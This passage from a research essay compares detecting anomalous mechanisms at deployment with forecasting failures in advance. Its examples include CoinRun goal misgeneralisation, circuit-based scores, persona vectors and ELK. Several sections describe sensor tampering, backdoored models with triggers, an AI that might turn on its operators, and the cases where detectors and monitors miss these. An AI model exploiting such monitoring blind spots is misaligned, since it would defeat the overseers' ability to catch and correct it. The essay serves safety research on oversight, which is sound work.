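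The question task is a clearer case. Disabling the predictive heads changed the average behaviour on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point and left performance on familiar ones perfect. The heads predicted the rule, but the models didn't seem to need them to follow it. (Another part of the network may have compensated for the loss, so this doesn't prove that the heads normally do nothing.)

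Causal tests on familiar data can also mislead. In the parentheses networks, the ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of this drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the test strings. Someone who experimented only on familiar data would have concluded that attention patterns hardly mattered. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports that simplified versions of small transformers matched the originals well on familiar data but less well on several kinds of unfamiliar data.

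A forecast doesn't require a causal explanation, just as a doctor can use a blood marker that doesn't cause the disease. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* makes the same comparison and argues for searching for such markers instead of reverse-engineering circuits. But researchers first have to establish the marker on a population of cases whose outcomes are known. Li and colleagues had hundreds of networks and a test set that cleanly separated the two rules. A developer with one large model and an ambiguity nobody has noticed has neither. Li and colleagues add that individual heads probably matter less in larger models and that meaningful patterns are harder to find outside artificial tasks.

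### Comparing circuits across domains

Li and colleagues forecast which of two known rules a network will follow. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) try to rank image classifiers by how accurate they will be on a new kind of image, without specifying what might go wrong. Their Circuit Alignment Score is based on the idea that a model that recognises dogs the same way in photos and paintings will probably also recognise them in sketches.

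A circuit here is the small part of a network that matters most for one class of image. The researchers extract circuits as follows:

1. Take a classifier that has already learned from a large image collection and freeze its weights.
2. Insert small trainable networks, called adapters, at three or so of its later layers. Train only these and the final classification layer.
3. Set one adapter unit to zero and measure how much the score for "dog" falls on pictures of dogs. Repeat this for the other units and keep those with the largest effects.
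4. Set each of these units to zero again and measure how the selected units in the next layer change. Draw a connection wherever the change is large enough.

This produces one graph for each class in each domain, such as dogs in photos or dogs in paintings. A formula called a graph kernel then scores the similarity of any two graphs from 0 to 1. The default version counts the small tree-shaped patterns they share.

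For c classes, let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. The score is the average same-class similarity minus the average cross-class similarity:

CAS = (1/c) Σᵢ S_ii − (1/(c(c − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} S_ij

Here is a made-up example with two classes:

| | Dogs in paintings | Horses in paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in photos | 0.8 | 0.3 |
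| Horses in photos | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The same-class average is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7 and the cross-class average is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so the score is 0.5.

The score can fall for two reasons. If the model used a rather different circuit for dogs in paintings, the 0.8 might drop to 0.4, which would lower the score to 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Banerjee and colleagues call this "circuit drift". If the circuit for dogs in photos instead came to resemble the one for horses in paintings, the 0.3 might rise to 0.7, and the score would also fall to 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. They call this "entanglement". The score is the same in both cases, but the matrix shows which one occurred and which classes are at risk.

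Banerjee and colleagues argue that comparing networks' activations can't predict how they will generalise. Two networks may compute the same late-layer activations on familiar images in different ways, and only one of those ways may still work in a new domain. Most of the detectors have the same limitation, because they examine activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them.

### How well the score ranks models

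The main test used PACS, a collection of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes of object. In each round, the models learned from three of these domains and the researchers predicted their ranking on the fourth. The 48 models covered every combination of four architectures, four training methods and three regularisation settings.

The measure of success is rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right and 0 if it is unrelated to the true order. The Circuit Alignment Score reached 0.88 on PACS, while CKA, the best measure of activation similarity, reached 0.58. A more important comparison is with ordinary accuracy on held-out images from the familiar domains, which developers measure anyway.

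| Dataset | Circuit Alignment Score | Accuracy on familiar domains | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Office-Home (65 classes) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet (345 classes) | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

The improvement over ordinary accuracy is about half as large as the improvement over CKA on PACS, but it is consistent. It also doesn't seem to come only from differences between training methods. Models trained with the standard method tended to score low on both circuit alignment and accuracy, while those trained with IRM, a method meant to make a model use the same cues in every domain, scored high on both. That difference alone would produce a correlation, but within a single training method the score still ranked the architectures with a correlation of 0.89 to 0.96.

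Circuit extraction is noisy, so the researchers also compared circuits from different sets of images in the same domain. On PACS, the average dissimilarity was 0.10 within a domain and 0.50 between domains, so most of the difference between domains is not due to noise.

It is unclear where the accuracy figures come from. The main text describes measuring each model's accuracy on the held-out domain, but a footnote attributes the true accuracies to the repository of DomainBed, a public benchmark. If those figures came from other training runs, the score and the accuracy would not describe exactly the same models.

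### What data the score needs

Banerjee and colleagues predict generalisation without any data from the target domain. They describe this as a forecast from the model's weights alone, but the method also needs trained adapters and labelled images from familiar domains. To extract a circuit for dogs, for example, they need images labelled as dogs from at least two such domains. On PACS they used three, which gives three pairs of domains to average over.

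The score depends on comparing different domains. When the researchers used a single domain, they could only compare it with itself, and the score's correlation with true accuracy fell to between about 0.4 and 0.5.

The score is computed without any data from the new domain, so it can't depend on what that domain is. A model trained on photos, paintings and cartoons gets the same score whether it is next used on sketches or X-rays. The forecast therefore relies on the new domain differing from the training domains in roughly the way they differ from each other. It would also be of little use to a developer whose training data came from a single source.

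### The unproved assumption

The mathematical argument for the score has two parts. Suppose that someone could average a model's score over every domain it might meet. Banerjee and colleagues prove that a sample of M domains will eventually put the models in the same order as this full average. For two models, the chance of getting the order wrong is at most

σ² / (M · m²)

where m is the difference between their full averages and σ is the standard deviation of that difference from one domain to another. For example, if both are 0.1 and M is 3, the chance is at most 0.01/(3 × 0.01), or about 33%. If m is only 0.05, the limit is 133%, which says nothing. The result also treats the domains as independent random draws, whereas the creators of a benchmark choose them by hand.

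The other part has to connect the score to accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues assume monotonicity, meaning that if one model is more accurate than another on average over all domains, it also has the higher average score. They don't prove this, and they offer an argument only for models with perfect accuracy, whose circuits for a class should have something in common across domains. Even that argument requires some images that could belong to either domain, and they measured almost no overlap between the photos and the sketches in PACS.

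The evidence for the assumption is therefore mostly the correlation itself. A correlation of 0.88 suggests that the assumption is roughly true for these models, although some pairs come out in the wrong order. The paper states that the correlation exceeds 0.77 in every setting, but it also reports weaker correlations of 0.68 for the quick drawings in DomainNet and 0.72 for the infographics.

### Forecasting and monitoring with the same circuits

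The Circuit Alignment Score is used only for prediction. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) use circuits both to choose a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. They study vision transformers, which apply the architecture of language models to images.

Their pre-deployment measure, Dependency Depth Bias, compares how much a model's circuit relies on deep and shallow layers. Both it and the Circuit Alignment Score forecast a ranking of models, but only Dependency Depth Bias uses unlabelled images from the target domain. A developer therefore needs to know where the model will be deployed and have sample images from there.

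On average, Peng and colleagues report that this measure correlated 13.4% better with performance than existing ones did. Averaging the rank correlations for individual tasks in the supplement to *Inside-Out* shows where the benefit lies:

| Dataset | What changes | Number of tasks | Accuracy on familiar images | Dependency Depth Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Visual style | 12 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
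| Terra Incognita (wildlife photos) | Location | 12 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | Hospital | 2 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The figures are for the version of the measure that did best overall. On PACS, it barely improved on ordinary accuracy. The models were easy to rank because some had no pretraining and averaged 20% accuracy on the unfamiliar domains, while the well-pretrained ones averaged between 66% and 70%. The circuits helped much more when the location or the hospital changed.

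These results also benefit from hindsight, because Peng and colleagues designed the measure after looking for connections between layers that went along with good generalisation on these same tasks. They also had to choose where shallow layers end and deep ones begin, and for one version of the measure, the average rank correlation varied from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the cut-off. A developer could not be sure that the same cut-off would work on a new task.

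The post-deployment measure, the Circuit Shift Score, follows one model over time. It measures the distance between a circuit extracted from familiar images and one extracted from a batch of new images. One version compares how the two circuits rank their connections by strength. Suppose three connections have strengths of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 on familiar images and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 on new ones. The two strongest have swapped places, so the rank correlation between the circuits is 0.5, compared with 1 for identical rankings.

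This comes close to mechanistic anomaly detection, but it estimates the model's accuracy on a whole batch, so it can't identify which image the model got wrong. It would work well for detecting that a hospital had switched to a new scanner, but poorly for detecting a single image with a planted trigger.

Peng and colleagues set an alarm threshold by artificially distorting familiar images, for example with fog, blur or cartoon effects. The threshold will be reliable only if real changes affect the circuit in a similar way. Extracting a circuit from 32 images takes about 1.6 seconds, roughly 13 times as long as classifying them.

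The Circuit Shift Score correlated 34.1% better with accuracy than earlier measures. Banerjee and colleagues compared it with their own score on vision transformers. The Circuit Shift Score did better on PACS (0.98 against 0.91) but slightly worse on Office-Home (0.81 against 0.83) and DomainNet (0.70 against 0.74). Access to the new images did not guarantee a better prediction, although the rival score's developers ran the comparison.

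### Forecasting traits from fine-tuning data

Chatbot developers may care less about accuracy than about whether fine-tuning will make the model flatter users or give dangerous advice. They can use persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, to predict such changes from the fine-tuning data before training.

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automatic procedure for finding one, given only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The vector is the model's average activation on responses that show the trait minus its average activation on responses that do not. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

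To forecast the effect of a dataset, Chen and colleagues compare its answers with those the model would have given to the same questions. If v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1, the forecast is based on

(average activation on the dataset's answers − average activation on the model's own answers) · v

Suppose there are only two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the dataset's answers average (2, 3) and the model's own answers average (1, 1), the difference is (1, 2), and its dot product with v is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Training on this data would push the model towards the trait. A difference of (0.8, −0.6) would give 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the data would still differ from the model's own answers, but not in the direction of this trait.

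Chen and colleagues found that this quantity correlated strongly with how much of the trait models showed after fine-tuning. The method forecasts the strength of one named trait. It cannot forecast a trait that nobody has thought to look for, because there is no vector for that trait.

The directions seem to be stable. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that they form early in a model's initial training, and that vectors from that stage still steer the finished chatbot. This makes it more plausible that a vector from before fine-tuning will mean the same thing afterwards.

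### How far a trait will spread

A trait that a model learns in one subject often appears in others. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice may start giving bad advice about home repairs. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) forecast how often this will happen. Their method doesn't look inside the model, which makes it a useful comparison for methods that do.

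They fine-tuned five language models under many different settings and used another language model to judge how often each one showed the trait. Let p_in be the rate in the subject of the training data and p_out the rate in another subject. The two rates roughly follow a straight line after a transformation:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β shows how readily the trait spreads. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, the forecasts would be:

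| Rate in the training subject | Position on the bell curve | α + β × position | Forecast for the other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% |
| 98% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% |

For a given pair of subjects, models of different sizes from different companies fell close to the same line. In 14 pairs, the line explained at least 90% of the variation, but this was measured on the models used to fit it. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out one model and forecast its rates from the others, the forecasts typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy but only 67% for unsafe advice. OLMo 3 7B had a slope of 0.16 for the spread of unsafe advice from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

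Developers can fit such a line only for a subject on which they have already tested several models. They could usually test the new model on that subject too, so the forecast saves effort but reveals little that a direct test would miss. It can't help with a subject that nobody has considered.

The line is more useful for deciding how to train a model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the learning rate, weight decay and length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so these settings reduced the spread of a trait mainly by weakening it in the training subject too. For unsafe advice, updating only the model's last three layers gave a lower slope than updating only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. Between medical advice and home repairs, the slope was 0.37 for the last three layers and 0.63 for the first three. The choice of layers made little difference to sycophancy,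 which appeared about as often in new subjects as in the training subject.

### Removing a feature that will mislead the model

Developers can also act on a forecast by removing whatever they expect to cause the bad behaviour. In 2024, Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method for doing this. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, much as the CoinRun agent could succeed by going right.

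Marks and colleagues broke the classifier's circuit down into sparse features, judged which ones related to gender, and switched those off. The classifier became much better at recognising professions in biographies where gender no longer predicted profession. They made this correction without using any such biographies.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the same idea during training. The researchers identify directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts and block them while the model learns, so it has to fit the data another way. Language models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the relevant concepts made such answers about ten times less frequent, and the models still learned the original task.

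In both methods, a researcher forecasts a single behaviour by judging that a feature fits the training data but will mislead the model elsewhere. The researcher has to recognise the feature and see that it is not part of the task, but doesn't need examples of the failure. For the CoinRun agent, this would have meant finding a feature for the right-hand wall and realising that the wall should not matter.

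## What each approach must assume about normal mechanisms

Developers who use a detector at deployment don't have to recognise a misleading feature, because the detector treats everything the model did on the trusted set as normal. But if a bad mechanism produced some of that behaviour, the detector will treat that mechanism as normal too. Flagging therefore depends on what the trusted set contains, while forecasting depends on how much evidence of the model's future behaviour already exists.

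### Good outputs for the wrong reasons

Flagging assumes that, on the trusted examples, the model gives the right outputs for the right reasons. Keenan and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their detector and acknowledge that a set of such examples may be hard to obtain.

Checking the outputs more carefully doesn't help. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a model that learns to say whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to judge the code or to predict the engineer's verdict. Both rules are optimal in training and differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The paper proves that a training method that doesn't favour any one of several equally capable models may produce one that predicts the verdict. If the engineer makes mistakes that the model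 can learn, every fully capable model will predict the verdict.

Suppose the model has learned to predict the engineer's judgement of a program. It then uses only that mechanism on a trusted set of correctly labelled programs. When given a program with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, the model uses the same mechanism and calls the program correct, so the detector has nothing to flag.

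Developers can't easily fix this by collecting examples of the bad mechanism. Roger and colleagues left labelled tampering out of their trusted sets because labelling it would take an extra measurement, and they wanted methods that work even when that measurement can be tampered with too. It may also be too hard to build convincing fake examples while still knowing for certain what really happened.

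Xu offered Filan a tentative way to check the trusted set. A network with random parameters can't plan to hack the sensors, so if the diamond appears on camera, it is really there. Developers could then ask whether it appears for the same reason under the trained model, which might reveal that the model had started to tamper. This check would help less with the code model. A random network can't judge code at all, so both possible rules would look new.

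### Good mechanisms that the trusted set lacks

Flagging also assumes that the trusted set covers the good mechanisms that deployment will need. Filan gives the example of an AI journalist that has to report on an attempted coup in Russia, an event unlike any in its training. Xu hopes that the detector will not flag the AI for describing what its cameras show, as it always has, but it should flag the AI if it starts making things up. Filan replies that an AI running the Russian military would have to work out how to handle a mutiny, which might take reasoning it had never used before.

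This is the same problem that a new way of defending the diamond poses. ARC's second sensor is still the best response, but no one has turned it into a working method.

Coverage is also hard when the harmless mechanisms are numerous and rare. Suppose a model has 10,000 harmless mechanisms, each operating on one input in a million, and the trusted set contains a million examples. Each mechanism has about a 37% chance of never appearing in the set, so about 3,700 will be missing. Together, the missing mechanisms operate on 0.37% of new inputs, causing about one false alarm in every 270. That is far more than the one in a million that Xu expected for a single mechanism.

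Xu's policy of inspecting each flag and adding harmless mechanisms to the list would reduce this. Over the next million inputs, reviewers would see about 2,300 of the missing mechanisms for the first time, and they would have to notice if any were harmful.

### When the bad mechanism is the normal one

The most important assumption is that bad behaviour uses a different mechanism from good behaviour. This assumption fails for the CoinRun agent, which learned to run right on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end.

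A perfect detector would flag an input exactly when the agent uses a mechanism absent from the trusted set, which here consists of training levels on which the agent collected the coin. If "run right" produced all those successes, it is the normal mechanism. When the coin is in the middle of a level instead, the agent runs right past it and stops at the wall. This is the same mechanism, so the detector does not flag the level. Its scores would be no higher on levels with moved coins than on other levels, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

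ARC's proposed decision rule gives the same result. "The agent runs right" explains all the behaviour on the trusted set, so every plausibly good set of reasons must include it. It also fully explains the agent's behaviour on the new level.

Trinh and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this. They let an ordinary CoinRun agent hand over individual moves to an expert trained on levels with moved coins. One detector learned the smallest sphere that would enclose the agent's second-to-last-layer activations on training levels, then triggered handovers based on how far each new activation was from the centre. These handovers had no apparent connection with the coin, and the agent did about as well when handovers were random.

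A poor detector could also have caused this failure. But the researchers also trained a separate policy, on the moved-coin levels themselves, to decide when to ask for help. Given the game image, this policy asked for help 11.4% of the time with the coin present and never without it. Given only the agent's activations, it asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. This suggests that the activations did not represent the coin.

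Earlier layers may still have registered the coin. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image affected their agent's estimate of future reward. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, so the coin may have had some effect.

### Could a detector still catch the moved coin?

One reply is to add levels where running right doesn't lead to the coin. Developers who test the agent on these levels will see it run past the coin and won't need a detector. If they train it on enough of them, it will learn to seek the coin, and "run right" will no longer be the normal mechanism.

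How much variety this takes depends on the task. Shah and colleagues found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues varied the position of cheese in a maze, starting with the upper right corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the area where cheese could appear was quite large. In both cases, the extra data improved the model rather than the detector, and someone first had to suspect that position mattered.

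Another reply is to use several sensors. These help only if their readings differ when the two goals diverge. The agent's estimate of future reward would be a natural second sensor, but the coin did not discernibly affect that either. The game's score would distinguish the goals, because it rises only when the agent touches the coin. But the score reveals the failure even without a detector, and only after the agent has missed the coin.

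The remaining option is to ignore mechanisms and flag unusual inputs, since a coin in the middle of a level never appeared in training. Trinh and colleagues also tried their sphere method on the game images, where it did worse than on activations, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. The policy they trained on moved-coin levels shows that the image contains the necessary information, but a developer who had those levels could test the agent on them directly.

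Many standard methods judge how unusual an input is from a trained model's features or its uncertainty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither measures whether the input comes from a new distribution. A model can be uncertain about a familiar input, and an input from a familiar distribution can have unusual features. They report that larger models and more data do not solve the problem.

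In CoinRun, these methods fail in the opposite way, by missing a change. The coin was in a new place, but the agent's features didn't seem to respond to it, and the agent rarely became uncertain near it. Its uncertainty rose mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

### Models that switch strategy

Suppose a CoinRun agent seeks the coin on every training level but runs to the wall whenever the background is purple, a colour it never saw in training. On a purple level it behaves just like the real agent, but its normal mechanism is to seek the coin, so a perfect detector would flag the first purple level. Whether a detector can catch a failure therefore depends on the mechanism behind the model's earlier successes, even when the failures look identical.

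Backdoored and quirky models have this kind of switch by design. Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors in one language model, each with its own trigger and reply. A map based on correlations between loss traces separated the two kinds of triggered prompt from normal prompts and from each other. Results like this are encouraging for models that switch, but they provide little evidence about models that use a bad rule throughout.

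A switch need not come from an attacker or a hostile goal. ARC describes an AI that predicts honestly but suspects it is in a simulation. At key moments, it might decide that the simulators are about to introduce an error and change its prediction to match. ARC would expect a detector to catch this in the same way it would catch a model that turns on its operators.

### Differences that the detector can't see

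A change of mechanism also has to show up in what the detector measures. For example, Mahalanobis distance on activations performed close to chance when a backdoor depended on the user's job, although the weight-based detector found it easily.

The limit that Banerjee and colleagues describe for comparing networks also applies within a single network. A detector can't tell two mechanisms apart if they produce the same activations at the layer it reads.

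The best way to avoid missing anomalies is to combine different kinds of measurement, so that an anomalous mechanism escapes detection only if it looks normal in all of them. This still assumes that at least one measurement responds to the difference between normal and anomalous mechanisms.

Some evidence suggests that activations can reveal failures that nobody planted. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a failure detector for language-model agents. Its trusted set is activations from 64 successful runs. On 660 runs, the detector had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.670 for a method that looks for repeated cycles in an agent's actions. Many failed runs ended with the agent handing the task to a human, but a search for phrases that signal giving up reached only 0.594.

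The trusted runs in that test were successes, but the agents may have succeeded for the wrong reasons. The failures also include agents that simply got stuck. The result suggests that failing often changes an agent's computation, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal might look much more normal.

### Time to act on a flag

A correct flag is useful only if someone can still prevent or undo the harm. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent after each step and halts it before the next one. Each step consists of a thought, an action and an observation, so a suspect action has already happened by the time the system checks it. That may be good enough if the agent edited a file that has a backup, but not if it sent a payment that nobody can recall.

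Some detectors take several steps to raise an alarm. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) uses CUSUM, a standard method that accumulates surprise over time. Suppose the detector subtracts an allowance of 1 from each step's surprise and raises the alarm when the running total reaches 4. If an agent goes wrong and every step now has a surprise of 2.5, the total rises by 1.5 a step and reaches 4.5 at the third step, after three bad actions. A threshold of 1.5 would catch the first bad action, but a single odd, harmless step could also set off the alarm.

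Developers can gain time by checking a plan before the agent carries it out. In the vault example, the model predicts the result of an action, so the detector can examine the prediction while the diamond is still safe. Filan suggests the same for a model that plans to harm people, since the planning comes before the harm. This requires a model that plans in advance and a system that holds back the action until the check is complete. Keenan and colleagues' detector needed 12 seconds or more per input on language models, a delay that would be acceptable for approving a bank transfer but not for steering a car.

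ARC acknowledges that stopping the model can also be dangerous. If an AI runs a power grid, for example, operators would need a simpler system to take over.

Trinh and colleagues' expert is a small-scale version of such a backup. The agent always did better with the expert's help than alone, but asking for help at random times worked at least as well as asking when a detector triggered the request, so the benefit came from the expert rather than from good timing.

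### Describing the inputs of the future

A forecast is made before the actual inputs are known, so it depends on developers being able to describe or sample the inputs the model will meet. Samples provide little information about rare cases. If a million sampled inputs contain no instance of an event, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as three in a million, which would mean 3,000 instances in a billion uses.

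A description can leave out the feature that matters. Brown and Young forecast which of two objects an agent will choose in a maze, and describe each object only by its colour and shape. Because they leave out position, a coin at the wall and a coin in the middle of a level would have the same description.

The best reply is that a forecast can be conditional. "If the coin is not at the end, the agent will ignore it" would be useful even if nobody knew how often the coin would be elsewhere. But a person or an automatic search still has to come up with the condition.

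### Mechanisms that leave no trace

Forecasting also assumes that the mechanism that will matter has left a trace in data or weights that are available now. A mechanism that is inactive on all the available data leaves none in the activations. Filan's example of a model that changes its behaviour on day 50 makes this easy to show. Let one internal unit be

r = max(0, day − 49)

and let the model's output be 1 + v · r, where v is one of its weights. Model A has v = 0 and model B has v = −10. The available data covers days 1 to 40.

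| | Day 20 | Day 40 | Day 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit r, in both models | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output of model A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output of model B | 1 | 1 | −9 |

The two models have identical activations and outputs on all the available data. A forecast based only on these must therefore be the same for both models, so it will be wrong about at least one of them. More data from the same 40 days wouldn't help.

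Switching the unit off doesn't help either, because it is already at 0. Banerjee and colleagues' method keeps only units whose removal affects the output, so it would leave this unit out of the circuit.

A detector at deployment has an advantage because r takes a new value on day 50. But if the detector reads only activations, it will flag both models, and the flag on model A will be a false alarm. To flag only model B, it would have to measure r's effect on the output.

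The best defence of forecasting is that developers can look beyond activations. The weight v differs between the models and is easy to read in this small example. In a network with billions of weights, developers would have to find the unit and work out which inputs activate it. They could also search for inputs that activate inactive units, or watch the model during training, as ARC hopes to do. Watching training helps only if the mechanism was active at some point, as the leftover rule in Li and colleagues' parentheses networks may have been.

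### Stable mechanisms and transferable patterns

Forecasts from internal structure assume that mechanisms keep their role when the inputs change. This assumption failed for some of the attention heads that Li and colleagues used in their forecasts, which responded to different positions in familiar and unfamiliar strings. Such changes may still be gradual enough to track. In a controlled test with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, Banerjee and colleagues found that their alignment score changed steadily as they gradually shifted the domain.

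A mechanism can be stable and still be the wrong one. Even if the most accurate models have circuits that persist across domains, as Banerjee and colleagues argue, a model with persistent circuits may not be accurate. If all the dogs in the training photos and paintings stood on grass, a classifier could use the same grass-detecting circuit for both and get a high score, then fail on a dog at the beach. The CoinRun agent's "run right" mechanism is also stable. So a shared proxy can mislead both a detector and a forecast that measures only stability.

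The last assumption is that patterns from comparison models will apply to the new one. Brown and Young provide the best evidence for this. They trained 298 agents, in one or two stages, to seek objects in mazes. In their forecast, an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on a goal raises those values until the total reaches a target, and more noticeable features get a larger share.

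In a simplified example, suppose the target is 2, and shape receives 80% of any increase and colour 20%. After training on a red cross, "cross" has a value of 1.6 and "red" has a value of 0.4. Given a choice between a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should prefer the cross. A standard formula converts the difference of 1.2 into a 77% chance of choosing it.

When the same agent next trains on a red ring, the total has to rise by only 1.6, because "red" is already worth 0.4. "Ring" gains 1.28 and "red" gains 0.32, while "cross" keeps its value of 1.6. A red cross is then worth 2.32 and a red ring only 2, so the agent should still slightly prefer its old goal. Brown and Young observed both effects in real agents. Values from the first stage persisted, and a shared feature slowed the learning of new ones.

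The full method uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the choices of agents with two. This tests transfer, but only between agents with the same architecture and training algorithm.

In Brown and Young's mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in another maze. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The two results don't directly conflict, because the shapes and colours were different and some features are easier to learn than others. But anyone who applied "shape beats colour" as a general rule would have wrongly predicted that Langosco's agent would choose the red line.

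### Four difficult cases

The table compares the two approaches on four kinds of case, assuming a detector that can recognise any change of mechanism. Existing detectors can't do this.

| Case | Flagging at deployment | Prediction in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared proxy:** the same wrong rule produces the good behaviour and the bad | Raises no flag, because the rule is normal | Possible, because the rule is active on familiar data, but someone has to see how it differs from the intended one |
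| **Dormant mechanism:** a harmful rule is inactive on all available data | Can flag the first input that activates it | Impossible from activations alone, though weights or training history may help |
| **Harmless novelty:** the model handles a new situation well in a new way | Likely to raise a false alarm | Can identify the behaviour as harmless, if the forecast covers the situation |
| **Many rare mechanisms:** each is unlikely, but together they are common | False alarms add up, and reviewers may miss a harmful case among them | Can be right on average and still miss a rare harmful case |

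The first two rows give the strongest reason to use both approaches, because each might work where the other fails. A model could also have both problems, for example if it always followed a proxy that differed from the intended goal only on inputs that nobody could describe. Neither approach would then give a warning.

### Using forecasts and flags together

A forecast could help developers choose the trusted set. Suppose they suspect that a CoinRun agent has learned to head for the right-hand wall instead of the coin. They could build levels with the coin elsewhere, train the agent until it collects those coins, and use its successes on these levels as trusted examples. "Run right" would no longer explain the successes, so a detector could flag the agent if it later went back to that rule.

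The forecast would not have to be exactly right. "Go to the wall" was the wrong description of the agent's goal, because the agent kept going when it could pass through the wall. But levels with the coin away from the wall would still have exposed the problem.

Researchers have tested parts of this plan. Brown and Young forecast what agents would pursue, and Langosco and colleagues showed that a few levels with moved coins greatly improve the agent. Neither study used a forecast to choose a detector's trusted set, so the claim that this would improve detection remains untested.

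Developers could in turn use flags to correct a forecast. A flag on day 50 would show them that their description of future inputs had left out something about dates. They could then test the model on other dates and revise the forecast before the next release. Keenan and colleagues suggest that developers who have collected some anomalies could also lower an input's score if it correlates with them, which would help catch repeats, but they did not report testing this. Roger and colleagues similarly argue that developers can tolerate some tampering as long as the detector learns from these failures and eventually prevents them.

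There is limited evidence that deployment inputs can correct a proxy. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent continue learning on levels where the coin had been moved, without telling it when it had earned a reward. It collected the coin on 65.42% of the levels, a modest improvement of about six percentage points over the conventional agent. The agent was simply shown the new levels, and no detector selected the ones that mattered. A mechanistic detector could not have flagged them if the agent was running to the right for its normal reason.
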